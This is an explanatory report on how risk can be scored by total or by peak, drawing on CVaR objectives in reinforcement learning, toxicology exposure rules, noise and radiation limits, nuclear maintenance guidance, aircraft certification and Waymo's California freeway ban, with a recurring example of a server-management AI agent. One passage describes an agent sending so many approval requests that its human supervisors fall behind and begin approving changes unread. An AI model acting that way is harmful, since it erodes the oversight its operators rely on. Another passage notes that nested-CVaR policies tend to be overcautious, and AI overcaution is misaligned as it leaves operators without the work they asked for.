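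Nested measures are also convenient because the best action depends only on the current state and the step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) argue for static CVaR on the grounds that it describes the runs an operator will actually see, while nested policies tend to be overcautious and hard to interpret.

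How much the inconsistency matters probably depends on whether anyone can revise the plan during a run. An agent with a frozen policy will attempt the quick repair as instructed. If the agent replans as it goes, or the operator re-evaluates it mid-run, the plan that looked best at the start may never be carried out.

### A direct comparison

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained agents on both objectives. Each agent sold a one-year option on a basket of four US bank stocks for about $12, then traded the stocks daily to offset the risk. One agent minimised the static CVaR of its final loss. Six others minimised nested CVaR, each with a different function for fitting the risk estimates. The tests used 10,000 simulated price paths, and some started the agents with less than a year left. These are the average losses,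 in dollars, over the worst 5% of paths for the agents trained at that level:

| Time to expiry | Static agent | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.84–5.37 |
| 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34–4.84 |
| 8 months | 4.22 | 3.93–4.37 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64–3.98 |
| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58–3.68 |

The static agent did better than the nested one over the full year it had trained for, but worse over six months or less. Zhang and Godin explain that it held more stock because share prices usually rise, and the gains would protect against a bad final result. Holding more stock also made its wealth fluctuate more along the way, and over shorter periods the gains had too little time to build up. So the choice between static and nested CVaR depends partly on whether the operator can be sure of the horizon.

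The nested agents' own estimates of their risk were 6.6 to 8.4 times the static agent's figure. These estimates are useful for training but would badly mislead anyone who read them as expected losses. They were also hard to compute. For one agent, the fast method gave 108 and a slower one gave 154.

Training the static agent on a more extreme tail made its worst losses larger. The agent trained on the worst 5% of paths lost an average of 5.26 in its worst 1%. The one trained on the worst 1% lost an average of 9.42 there, and four of the six nested agents trained at that level did better. Zhang and Godin suspect that there were too few extreme samples to learn from. They fixed the random seed, so some of these differences could be luck, but a gap this large is a reason not to choose a tiny worst fraction just because it sounds safer.

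### Training for static CVaR

An agent can pursue static CVaR consistently if the fraction of worst runs it averages over changes during the run. In the disk example, a run with a corrupted disk is already in the worst 10%, so from then on the agent should judge repairs by their average outcome, which is CVaR at 100%.

One family of methods, known as dual decompositions, tracks this changing level by modeling an opponent who can make any run up to $1/a$ times as likely, acting one step at a time. When the opponent makes the corrupted disk ten times as likely, the level rises from 10% to 100%. A 2015 algorithm used this idea to search for a single policy that would choose actions based on the current level and be optimal from any starting level. In 2023, other researchers found a small example in which the algorithm returned a suboptimal policy.

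Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the step-by-step calculation fails because it can make a policy's worst runs look better than they are. In the example, the worst half of the runs all pass through one state. To single them out, the opponent would have to raise the level there to 100%, but the policy takes the action that leads to those runs only when the level is 50% or lower. The calculation therefore leaves out the bad runs.

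They also prove that no algorithm can find a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. In the same example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% in that state, but each requires a different action there. The proof covers deterministic policies, the usual setting for these methods. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

The older alternative is to track the cost so far. For a fixed threshold $q$, the minimisation formula asks the agent to keep $\max(C-q,0)$ small on average, so it needs to know how much of $q$ it has used, much like the remaining budget in Sauté RL. The drawback is that the agent learns how it did only at the end. Muni and colleagues spread the signal out by charging each step for the overspend it adds. If $C_t$ is the total cost before step $t$, the charge (without discounting) is

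$$\max(C_{t+1}-q,\,0)-\max(C_t-q,\,0).$$

With a threshold of 10 total hours, outages of 4, 8 and 3 hours incur penalties of 0, 2 and 3, which add up to the final excess of 5 hours.

The change matters most for discounted runs with no end. The older update rule's only bounded solution in that setting is zero everywhere, so an ordinary learner could converge to values that contain no information about risk. The new rule converges to the right values from any bounded starting point. One round of training also covers every risk level, because the operator selects a level by choosing the starting threshold. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand's result, which concerns policies that take the risk level as input rather than the spending.

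Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. When CVaR averaged over a smaller fraction of the worst runs, the robot entered fewer craters and switched to a longer, safer route. For small fractions, it had a better CVaR than a robot trained on average reward. The grid is small enough to store a value for every state at each of about 5,000 levels of accumulated penalty, and the method has not yet been shown to work with neural networks. Discounting also made late crater entries count for less.

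### Agents that never stop

Some agents never finish a run, so there are no completed runs to rank. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that neither static nor nested CVaR suits an agent that learns indefinitely. A static measure needs an end date, because without one the agent would need unlimited memory, but the measure then ignores everything after that date. They reject nested measures on the grounds that time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky one option looks relative to another.

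The second objection seems too strong. Ordinary expected cost is time-consistent by the same definition, even though expectations change with evidence. Time consistency rules out only reversals that would happen whatever the agent observed.

Their alternative, an *ergodic* risk measure, uses only a recent stretch of experience and doesn't enforce time consistency. The main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward. In a simple two-state task, their agent moved to the less risky state when the researchers made it more risk-averse. In a second task, it kept finding the state with the better CVaR as the rewards changed.

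This measure ranks steps rather than runs, so it doesn't distinguish bad steps that cluster in a few stretches from bad steps that are spread out evenly. When the agent has to choose a policy, the theory also assumes that it can get from any state to any other. Permanently losing a database violates that assumption, so the measure suits downtime and late backups better than it suits database loss, which the server company fears most.

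## What do limits on radiation, noise and chemicals show about dose and peaks?

CVaR does not specify whether to score a run by its total or its peak. Toxicologists and workplace regulators have faced the same choice for about a century. They also have measurements of how harm changes with intensity and duration, which designers of AI agents mostly lack.

### From Haber's rule to the exponent n

*Dose* is exposure accumulated over time. In the early 1900s the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed that, for a given poisonous gas and a given effect such as death, concentration multiplied by time is constant:

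$$C\,t = k.$$

Under Haber's rule, doubling the concentration of a gas halves the time it takes to do the same harm. Breathing 100 parts per million (ppm) for 10 minutes should therefore do the same harm as breathing 10 ppm for 100 minutes, because both doses are 1,000 ppm-minutes.

Haber knew that the rule had exceptions. Ten Berge and colleagues looked for them in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* (1986), which re-analysed the raw data from published inhalation studies that had varied both concentration and time. The simple product did not always predict deaths well, but a version with an exponent often did:

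$$C^{\,n}\,t = k.$$

The exponent $n$ differs between chemicals. At $n=2$, the short exposure comes to $100^2 \times 10 = 100{,}000$ and the long one to $10^2 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, so the short one is ten times as large.

If the concentration varies, we can add up $C^n$ over time. Taking the $n$th root then makes different exponents easier to compare:

$$L_n = \Big(\int_0^T C(t)^n\,dt\Big)^{1/n}.$$

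| $n$ | 100 ppm for 10 minutes | 10 ppm for 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 316 | 100 |
| 3 | 215 | 46 |
| 10 | 126 | 16 |
| 100 | 102 | 10.5 |

At $n=1$, $L_n$ is the ordinary dose. At a constant concentration, $L_n$ equals $C\,t^{1/n}$, which approaches $C$ as $n$ grows. When the concentration varies, the highest values dominate the integral as $n$ grows, and $L_n$ approaches the peak. Integrated and peak exposure are therefore the two ends of one scale, with many possible objectives in between.

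A small change in the exponent $n$ can reverse a ranking. If we treated the hourly hazards of the server agent's two plans as concentrations, the steady plan would look safer at any $n$ above about 1.11. But the survival formula fixes the exponent at 1 for hazard rates. We do have to choose an exponent for costs such as downtime or exposed records, because an hour at ten times the intensity may do more or less than ten times the harm.

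### Measuring the exponent

If two exposures kill the same share of animals, then $C_1^n t_1 = C_2^n t_2$, and so

$$n = \frac{\ln(t_2/t_1)}{\ln(C_1/C_2)}.$$

Suppose half the animals die after 10 minutes at 100 ppm. If killing half at 50 ppm takes 20 minutes, $n$ is 1, and if it takes 40 minutes, $n$ is 2. Ten Berge and colleagues used probit analysis, a statistical method that can fit this relationship to all the deaths and survivals at once. Researchers can't estimate $n$ from an experiment in which every exposure lasts equally long, however many animals they use. A safety test that runs every agent for the same number of hours has the same limitation.

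For about 90% of the roughly 20 chemicals in the 1986 analysis, $n$ was between 1 and 3. The US committee that sets emergency exposure levels needs a level for each of five durations, from 10 minutes to 8 hours, and experiments seldom cover them all. When it has no better data, it uses the ends of this range, assuming $n=1$ to extrapolate to longer exposures and $n=3$ to extrapolate to shorter ones.

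Both of the committee's default assumptions are cautious, because each gives a lower limit than the alternative. If 100 ppm is the right level for one hour, the level for eight hours is 12.5 ppm with the default of $n=1$ and 50 ppm with $n=3$. For 10 minutes, it is about 182 ppm with the default of $n=3$ and 600 ppm with $n=1$.

An operator who doesn't know $n$ could similarly assume that harm adds up in full when extrapolating from a short trial to a long deployment, and that harm grows faster than intensity when extrapolating from ordinary use to a burst of activity. But the range from 1 to 3 comes from poisonous gases, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for downtime.

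### Thresholds and recovery

Some poisons don't fit the formula at any value of $n$. Henschler (1984) recounts experiments, published by Flury and Heubner in 1919, in which hydrogen cyanide did not kill below a certain concentration, however long the exposure lasted. The formula predicts that even a trace will eventually kill, because $C^n t$ keeps growing with time for any fixed $n$. Phosgene, which damages the lungs, behaved differently from cyanide.

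One remedy is to count only the concentration above a threshold $C_0$. *Reduced Life Expectancy Model for Effects of Long Term Exposure on Lethal Toxicity with Fish* credits Warren with an early rule of this kind, $(C-C_0)\,t = k$. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* uses a version that also has an exponent. With a threshold of 10 ppm and an exponent of 1, the dose in the earlier example is zero for the 100-minute exposure and 900 ppm-minutes for the 10-minute one.

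A threshold can also result from recovery. Suppose the body clears a poison at a rate proportional to the amount $D$ it contains, with a recovery time $\tau$:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = C - \frac{D}{\tau}.$$

At a constant concentration, $D$ rises and levels off at $C\tau$. If harm begins when $D$ reaches some level $D^*$, any concentration below $D^*/\tau$ is safe indefinitely. With a recovery time of 20 minutes, 100 ppm for 10 minutes brings $D$ to about 790, and 10 ppm for 100 minutes brings it to about 200. The short exposure is much more dangerous, although the two doses are equal.

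Recovery makes little difference to exposures much shorter than $\tau$, so they accumulate as Haber's rule predicts. For exposures much longer than $\tau$, only the concentration matters. Harm from the same hazard can therefore depend on the total dose over an hour but on the peak concentration over a month.

### Several limits at once

Workplace regulators often set more than one limit for the same chemical. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits benzene to an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour shift and 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. Under the eight-hour limit alone, a worker could breathe 32 ppm for 15 minutes and stay within the rules by avoiding benzene for the rest of the shift. The short-term limit prevents this, but it still allows one minute at 75 ppm if the worker breathes none for the other 14.

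A *ceiling* is a limit that exposure may not exceed at any moment. OSHA's ceiling for chlorine, a fast-acting irritant, is 1 ppm. If an employer can't measure the air continuously, OSHA assesses the ceiling as a 15-minute average, so in practice a peak limit can be only as strict as the available measurements allow.

All three limits cap the highest average over a window of time, but the windows differ in length. A very short window gives a peak limit, and a window as long as the run gives a limit on the total. The server company could use both kinds of limit by allowing up to 25 hours without a backup over a whole run, but no more than two in any day.

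Multiple limits also make sense because one substance can cause several kinds of harm. Years of exposure to benzene can lead to leukaemia, while a brief high concentration can cause dizziness or unconsciousness. A single exponent can't describe both effects accurately.

### Trading loudness for time

Noise limits use an explicit rate of exchange between intensity and duration. Decibels are logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound intensity, and an increase of 3 means about twice. (The "A" in dBA means that the measurement gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best.)

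The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, recommends a noise limit of 85 dBA for eight hours and halves the allowed time for every 3 decibels above that. OSHA, which sets the legal limit, starts at 90 dBA for eight hours and halves the time for every 5 decibels. At 100 dBA, NIOSH allows 15 minutes and OSHA allows two hours. If OSHA kept its 90 dBA starting point but halved the time for every 3 decibels, it would allow about 48 minutes.

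The NIOSH rule treats equal amounts of sound energy as equally harmful, which corresponds to $n=1$ for intensity. OSHA's 5-decibel rule corresponds to $n \approx 0.6$, so it gives loud periods less weight than their share of the sound energy. A worker who spends two hours at 100 dBA receives 2.5 times the sound energy of one who spends eight hours at 90 dBA, but both are exactly at OSHA's limit. The usual argument for OSHA's rule is that noise at work comes with breaks, during which the ear partly recovers. That argument is weaker when the two loud hours are continuous.

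These exponents depend on the unit of measurement. Intensity is proportional to the square of sound pressure, so in terms of pressure the NIOSH exponent is 2 and the OSHA exponent is about 1.2. Anyone who designs a penalty for an agent also chooses a unit and an exponent, perhaps without noticing. For example, summing the square of the number of exposed records applies $n=2$ to that number.

Both agencies also cap impulses, such as gunshots or hammer blows, at a peak of 140 decibels. The trading rule alone would permit very loud sounds if they were short enough. The NIOSH formula, for example, would allow 150 dBA for almost a hundredth of a second, but a sound that loud can injure the ear immediately.

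### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

Radiation can do two kinds of harm that call for different limits. Tissue effects, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of two years, but would then have to receive none in the other three. The US limit is 50 mSv a year, which allows up to 250 mSv over five years, compared with the ICRP's 100.

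Both limits rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, down to zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a coefficient of about 5% per 1,000 mSv for fatal cancer in its 2026 proposal to rewrite its radiation rules. With that coefficient, a member of the public who received the legal maximum of 1 mSv a year for 70 years would have an added risk of 0.35%, on top of an average risk of about 20%. In its simplest form, the model is Haber's rule with $n=1$, so a millisievert does the same harm whether it arrives in a minute or over a year. Many risk estimates instead apply a correction factor that lowers the risk per millisievert at low doses and low dose rates.

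The dispute is about doses too small to study directly. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, the risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to roughly 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. At 10 mSv, the model predicts 0.05 percentage points of extra risk. A study would need about ten million people in each of two groups to detect that increase reliably against a background risk of 20%, even if the groups were otherwise identical.

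Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, and some argue that low doses are beneficial. In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the model and double the limit for workers. The NRC refused in 2021, saying there was no compelling evidence that low doses were beneficial. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the model.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the linear model because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also rejects a system in which any dose below the limit counts as harmless. In support, it cites a 2020 analysis that concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for US workers.

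### Doses below the limit

The proposal would instead remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that ALARA obliges operators to keep reducing doses that are already within the limits. The NRC wants to replace it with fixed thresholds that trigger specific precautions, such as training above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, the agency's chairman, Nieh, objects to an open-ended expectation of further reductions and says that clearer rules can improve safety.

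*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports several experts' doubts about eliminating ALARA. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it rather than eliminate it. Kathryn Higley, who heads the US council on radiation protection, liked parts of the proposal but worried about keeping the 50 mSv limit without ALARA, which has helped keep average doses well below that limit. As an example of pursuing low doses too single-mindedly, she said that full protective equipment slows workers down and that the heat could harm them more than a small dose of radiation would.

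If the linear model is right, Higley's concern about the limit seems right too, because risk doesn't jump at 50 mSv and each millisievert below it still adds risk. The NRC and the industry's trade association expect doses to stay low anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

Two other proposed changes show how far a regulator can go in treating risk as a total. The first would let workers use the dose they didn't receive in earlier years. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of the past four years would have 210 mSv left from a five-year allowance of 250, and could receive up to 100 mSv this year, twice the ICRP's annual maximum. The NRC argues that annual limits are portions of a lifetime total and that 100 mSv is still below the thresholds for tissue effects. But under the linear model, using the leftover dose still adds to the worker's risk of cancer.

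The second change would remove the limit of 0.02 mSv in any hour for areas open to the public. According to the NRC, receiving the full annual 1 mSv at once would do minimal harm, so the annual limit is enough. This follows from $n=1$, but an hourly limit can also give early warning. A source that delivers 1 mSv an hour uses up the annual limit in the first hour, and an operator who checks only the annual total could find out much too late. The NRC would still let operators keep hourly limits voluntarily.

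These changes are still proposals. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that they would keep the existing dose limits and would not require current licence holders to change their practices. In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. The Energy Department, which sets its own rules, had already stopped using ALARA.

### Adding doses across people

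*Collective dose* is the sum of the doses that everyone in a group receives. Ten people with 100 mSv each and 1,000 people with 1 mSv each both have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and the linear model predicts 0.05 fatal cancers in each group. Bringing in extra workers to keep each one under the limit therefore does not lower the collective dose.

A regulator can put a price on collective dose. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem (in 2014 dollars) as an example; 100 person-rem equal 1 person-sievert. At that price, shielding that costs $20,000 and saves 3 person-rem would be worth only $15,600, so an operator could justify leaving it out. Using the NRC's cancer coefficient, the price works out to about $10 million per death avoided. It resembles the penalty on each unit of cost in CMDP training, except that each worker's individual dose is also limited.

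Collective dose can mislead when it adds up tiny doses across a huge population. If ten million people each receive 0.01 mSv, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts, which implies five deaths, but no study could confirm a risk from doses that small. The ICRP advises against calculating deaths this way. Collective dose also doesn't show whether the harm comes all at once, and neither does the expected number of lost databases among the 1,000 banks.

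### Which harms from agents accumulate?

Leaked personal data comes closest to a radiation dose because nobody can make a medical history private again once it is public. Leaking 100 patients' records a day for ten days exposes as many people as leaking 1,000 in one day. A limit on the total number of people affected is therefore a sensible starting point, but the count is imperfect. Leaking the same record twice adds little harm, while several harmless-looking facts about one person can reveal more together than separately. Leaked passwords are different because the company can change them, so the danger depends on how many still work.

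Requests for human approval behave more like cyanide. Suppose the server agent sends its supervisors 1,000 requests, and they can carefully review 20 an hour. At 10 requests an hour for 100 hours, they keep up. At 100 an hour for 10 hours, they end with a backlog of 800 and will probably start approving changes without reading them. A limit on total requests would treat the two cases as equal, so the company should limit the rate or the backlog.

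Downtime could fall anywhere on the scale, but the company may be able to measure where. It could compare outages that affected all its servers for an hour with longer outages that affected a tenth of them. If the partial outages drive away as many customers after 10 hours, $n$ is about 1. If they take 100 hours to do so, $n$ is about 2. The company would need records of many outages, and some customers may leave for other reasons.

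The company either has the database or has permanently lost it, so only the chance of losing it builds up over time.

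## What do operators of reactors, aircraft and driverless cars limit?

Damage to a reactor core, like the loss of the company's database, either happens or doesn't. Reactor operators routinely estimate its probability, so they have had to decide whether to limit the hazard rate, its total over time, or both. Aircraft designers and operators of driverless cars face a similar choice.

### Maintenance at a nuclear plant

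A nuclear plant has backup pumps, diesel generators and other equipment to keep the fuel from overheating. Some of this equipment needs maintenance while the reactor is running, and the reactor has fewer defences until the work is finished.

The *core damage frequency* is the expected number of core-damage accidents per year, which engineers calculate from a model of how equipment can fail. It is a hazard rate, stated per year rather than per hour. Taking a generator out of service raises it, and the increase over the frequency with all equipment available is the *incremental core damage frequency*. Multiplying the increase by the duration of the job gives the *incremental core damage probability*:

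$$\text{added probability} = \text{added frequency per year} \times \frac{\text{hours}}{8{,}760}.$$

The US industry's guidance is NUMARC 93-01, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which sets thresholds for both the rate and the total. It urges care before a plant voluntarily enters any state with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year. This figure is the plant's whole frequency, not just the increase. Operators who enter such a state should stay in it only very briefly and understand which events are causing the risk.

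The guideline has separate thresholds for the probability that a job adds:

| Added probability of core damage | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Consider factors the numbers leave out, and take extra precautions |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Don't normally enter this state voluntarily |

How long a job can last before it reaches these thresholds depends on the added frequency:

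| Added frequency per year | Time to reach 1 in a million | Time to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 876 hours | 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 hours | 876 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 hours | 88 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 53 minutes | 9 hours |

The extra precautions lower the product of hazard and duration by reducing either factor. A plant can shorten the job by laying out parts beforehand or working around the clock. It can also lower the hazard during the job by keeping other work away from the remaining backup equipment.

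A frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year is about 1 in 9 million per hour, which is close to the server agent's hazard while it works on copies under the spiky plan. During the database migration, its hazard is about 44,000 times higher. Core damage is far worse than losing a database, but reactor operators already treat a hazard of about 1 in 9 million per hour as unusual.

### Why limit the rate as well?

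According to the survival formula, a short job at a high hazard is no worse than a longer job at a lower hazard if the totals are equal. Five minutes at a frequency of 1 in 10 per year adds a probability of slightly less than 1 in a million. By that measure alone, the job would need only normal work controls.

The job might take longer than five minutes. If it takes an hour, it adds a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 and exceeds both thresholds. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the same overrun would hardly matter. A ceiling on the rate therefore protects against underestimating how long a job will take. It also gives operators a reason to re-examine states in which very little equipment is left to keep an ordinary fault from becoming an accident, where an error in the model could matter most.

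The total has a different weakness because it depends on the period a plant chooses. The guideline allows a plant to add up the risk over the whole time equipment is out of service or over a fixed interval, such as a shift or a week. A 40-hour job at an added frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year adds a risk of about 4.6 in a million, enough to call for extra precautions. Over a single eight-hour shift, the same job adds 0.9 in a million, which is below the threshold for those precautions.

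Ten jobs at 0.9 in a million each need only normal controls, but together they add almost 1 in 100,000. The guideline therefore recommends that plants that routinely cross the thresholds consider assessing the aggregate effect on their average risk. This advice would not apply to a plant whose jobs all fall just under the lower threshold. Separate performance criteria for important equipment partly control the total but do not cap it directly.

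### How the regulator grades mistakes

US regulations require nuclear plants to assess and manage the risk of maintenance. They do not forbid taking that risk, as the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020) points out. When a plant gets its assessment wrong, inspectors grade the error by its *risk deficit*, the true added probability minus the plant's estimate.

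The NRC uses the change in annual core damage frequency in its other gradings of reactor safety. It uses the time-integrated figure for maintenance because the risk from a temporary state grows for as long as the state lasts. Under an annual frequency, an error that lasted ten minutes would get the same grade as one that lasted two weeks. Much of the harm from an error is also likely to come from how long it lasts, since operators who do not know their plant is in a dangerous state have no reason to hurry out of it.

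Under the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020), a deficit of up to 1 in a million is a green finding, the least serious. Larger deficits are white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red above that. The NRC divides the deficit by ten if the plant took precautions in three or more categories, and by about three if it took them in one or two. It uses these round numbers because the benefits of most precautions are hard to quantify.

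Two of the NRC's invented examples show how the total responds to both factors. In one, a plant puts the added probability of some maintenance at 1 in a million but forgets to count a backup cooling system that is out of service for 12 days. The correct added frequency is 6.36 in 100,000 per year, so the added probability is

$$6.36\times10^{-5} \times \frac{288}{8{,}760} \approx 2.1\times10^{-6}.$$

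The deficit is about 1.1 in a million, which makes it a white finding. The added frequency stayed far below 1 in 1,000 per year, so a check on the rate alone would have missed the problem.

In the other example, a plant plans a 100-hour job at an added frequency of 8.76 in 10,000 per year, which gives an added probability of 1 in 100,000. It overlooks work on the electrical switchyard and a set of batteries, and the job runs 18 hours late, partly because of missing parts. The correct frequency is about seven times the plant's estimate, and the added probability over 118 hours is 8.2 in 100,000. The NRC subtracts the plant's estimated probability and an allowance of 1 in a million, leaving 7.1 in 100,000, which is a yellow finding. The 18-hour delay alone adds about 1.3 in 100,000, more than the plant estimated for the whole job.

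This imaginary plant has a core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year when all its equipment is available. The job therefore carried as much risk as about 80 years of operation in that state.

### Averages over flights

Aircraft designers start with an average. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the *average probability per flight hour* of a dangerous failure is

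$$\frac{\text{expected occurrences over the life of all airplanes of the type}}{\text{total flight hours of those airplanes}}.$$

Aircraft engineers normally calculate the probability of a failure during a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's length in hours. The more serious the outcome, the lower this hourly average has to be. It should be on the order of 1 in a billion or less for a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

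Dividing a failure's probability by flight hours can hide a few dangerous minutes. Suppose a failure can happen only in the last five minutes of a five-hour flight, with a probability of 5 in a billion. The average is 1 in a billion per hour, but the hazard during those five minutes is 60 times that average. On a one-hour flight, the same failure would average 5 in a billion per hour, even though the passengers' risk per flight would be the same.

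Averaging also hides differences between flights. An airplane may have a backup valve that can break without anyone noticing until the next inspection, which engineers call a *latent* failure. Failure of the main valve is harmless while the backup works, but would be catastrophic once the backup has broken. The average combines many safe flights with a few dangerous ones.

*Specific risk* is the risk on a flight where one of these hidden failures is already present. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for new designs of large airplanes, added limits on this risk. The FAA explains that weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents, and that under the existing rules it could have certified an airplane in which one more failure would cause a disaster.

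The new limits are in section 25.1309(b)(5). They apply to each catastrophic failure condition that results from two failures, if either could remain latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show all of the following:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once any single latent failure has occurred, the remaining average probability of the catastrophe, from all subsequent active failures, is "remote". The FAA's guidance puts this on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
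- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

The limit on the overall average still applies. These four designs all have an average of 1 in a billion per hour:

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Hazard per hour once it is present | Within both new numerical limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No, the hazard is too high |
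| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000,000 | No, the hidden failure is too common |

The rejected design in the top row would make a few flights extremely dangerous. The one in the bottom row, also rejected, would leave a tenth of all flights with no remaining backup, so their safety would depend on a very small failure rate that engineers might have estimated wrongly.

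A manufacturer can meet the 1/1000 limit by scheduling inspections. If the backup valve has a 1 in a million chance of breaking per flight hour, an inspection every 1,000 flight hours keeps the chance of a hidden break below 1/1000. The chance averages about half that between inspections, so the limit applies to the last flight before an inspection rather than an average one.

The server company has a similar problem with its backups. If a backup silently becomes unusable at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, restoring a test copy every 100 hours would meet the same standard. The company would also have to limit the chance that the live database fails while the backup is unusable. Its agent's average hazard might look low even if nobody had ever tested a backup.

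A conditional limit also works when nobody can estimate how often the first failure happens. The FAA considers it impractical to calculate probabilities for jammed flight controls, so it excludes jams from its requirements on average probability. Instead, manufacturers must assume that a jam has happened and show that the airplane can still land safely. Any additional failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1/1000 or less. An operator of an AI agent could similarly assume that the agent has misread an instruction and limit the resulting damage, without estimating how often that happens.

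### Near misses on the road

Road-safety researchers often study near misses because crashes are rare. *Time-to-collision* is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a car approaching the one in front, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Researchers commonly score an encounter by its minimum time-to-collision, which measures how close the vehicles came to colliding at the worst moment.

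Michiel Minderhoud and Piet Bovy proposed two measures that take account of duration in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment* (2001). Both start from a threshold $\theta$, below which a time-to-collision counts as unsafe. One adds up the time spent below the threshold. The other, *time-integrated time-to-collision*, also counts how far below it the car was:

$$\mathrm{TIT} = \sum_t \max\big(\theta - \mathrm{TTC}(t),\,0\big)\,\Delta t.$$

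Suppose one driver approaches slower cars too quickly ten times during a trip, each time spending a second at a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds. Another does so once, spending a second at a time-to-collision of 1 second. These are their scores with a threshold of 3 seconds:

| | Ten mild approaches | One close approach |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | 2.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Time below the threshold | 10 seconds | 1 second |
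| Time-integrated score | 5 | 2 |

The second driver looks more dangerous by the minimum, but the first looks more dangerous by both measures of duration. Lowering the threshold to 2 seconds reverses the integrated ranking because the ten mild approaches no longer count. The integrated scores are equal at a threshold of about 2.7 seconds, so an analyst's choice of threshold could determine which driver looks more dangerous.

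The time-to-collision at which a car must brake also depends on its speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second per second needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$. To stop before a stationary obstacle, it must therefore start braking before its time-to-collision falls below $v/16$ seconds. That is 0.75 seconds at 12 metres per second, a typical city speed, and about 1.9 seconds at 30 metres per second on a freeway. A time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds is therefore enough to stop in the city but not on the freeway. Neither the minimum nor the integrated measure accounts for this unless the threshold varies with speed.

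Both measures also leave out a driver who follows five metres behind a truck at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so there is no time-to-collision, even though the driver would have almost no time to react if the truck braked. To turn any of these scores into a probability of injury, researchers need separate evidence on how often such situations end in crashes.

### Waymo's average and California's ban

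Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven far enough to count actual injuries. In the comparisons it publishes, its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

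The two judgments are compatible, because an average over all the cars' miles contains little information about construction zones. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway construction zone, and the cars are 1,000 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. This would raise their overall injury rate by only about 10%. If outside these zones they had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they would still have about 78% fewer overall.

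Repeated incidents of the same kind suggest a fault in the software, and every car running that software may have it. The DMV may have imposed the ban for this reason, rather than because it cares more about peaks than totals. The terms of the ban fit this explanation. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, rather than until its crash rate falls to some level. The DMV also did not restrict the company's service on city streets.

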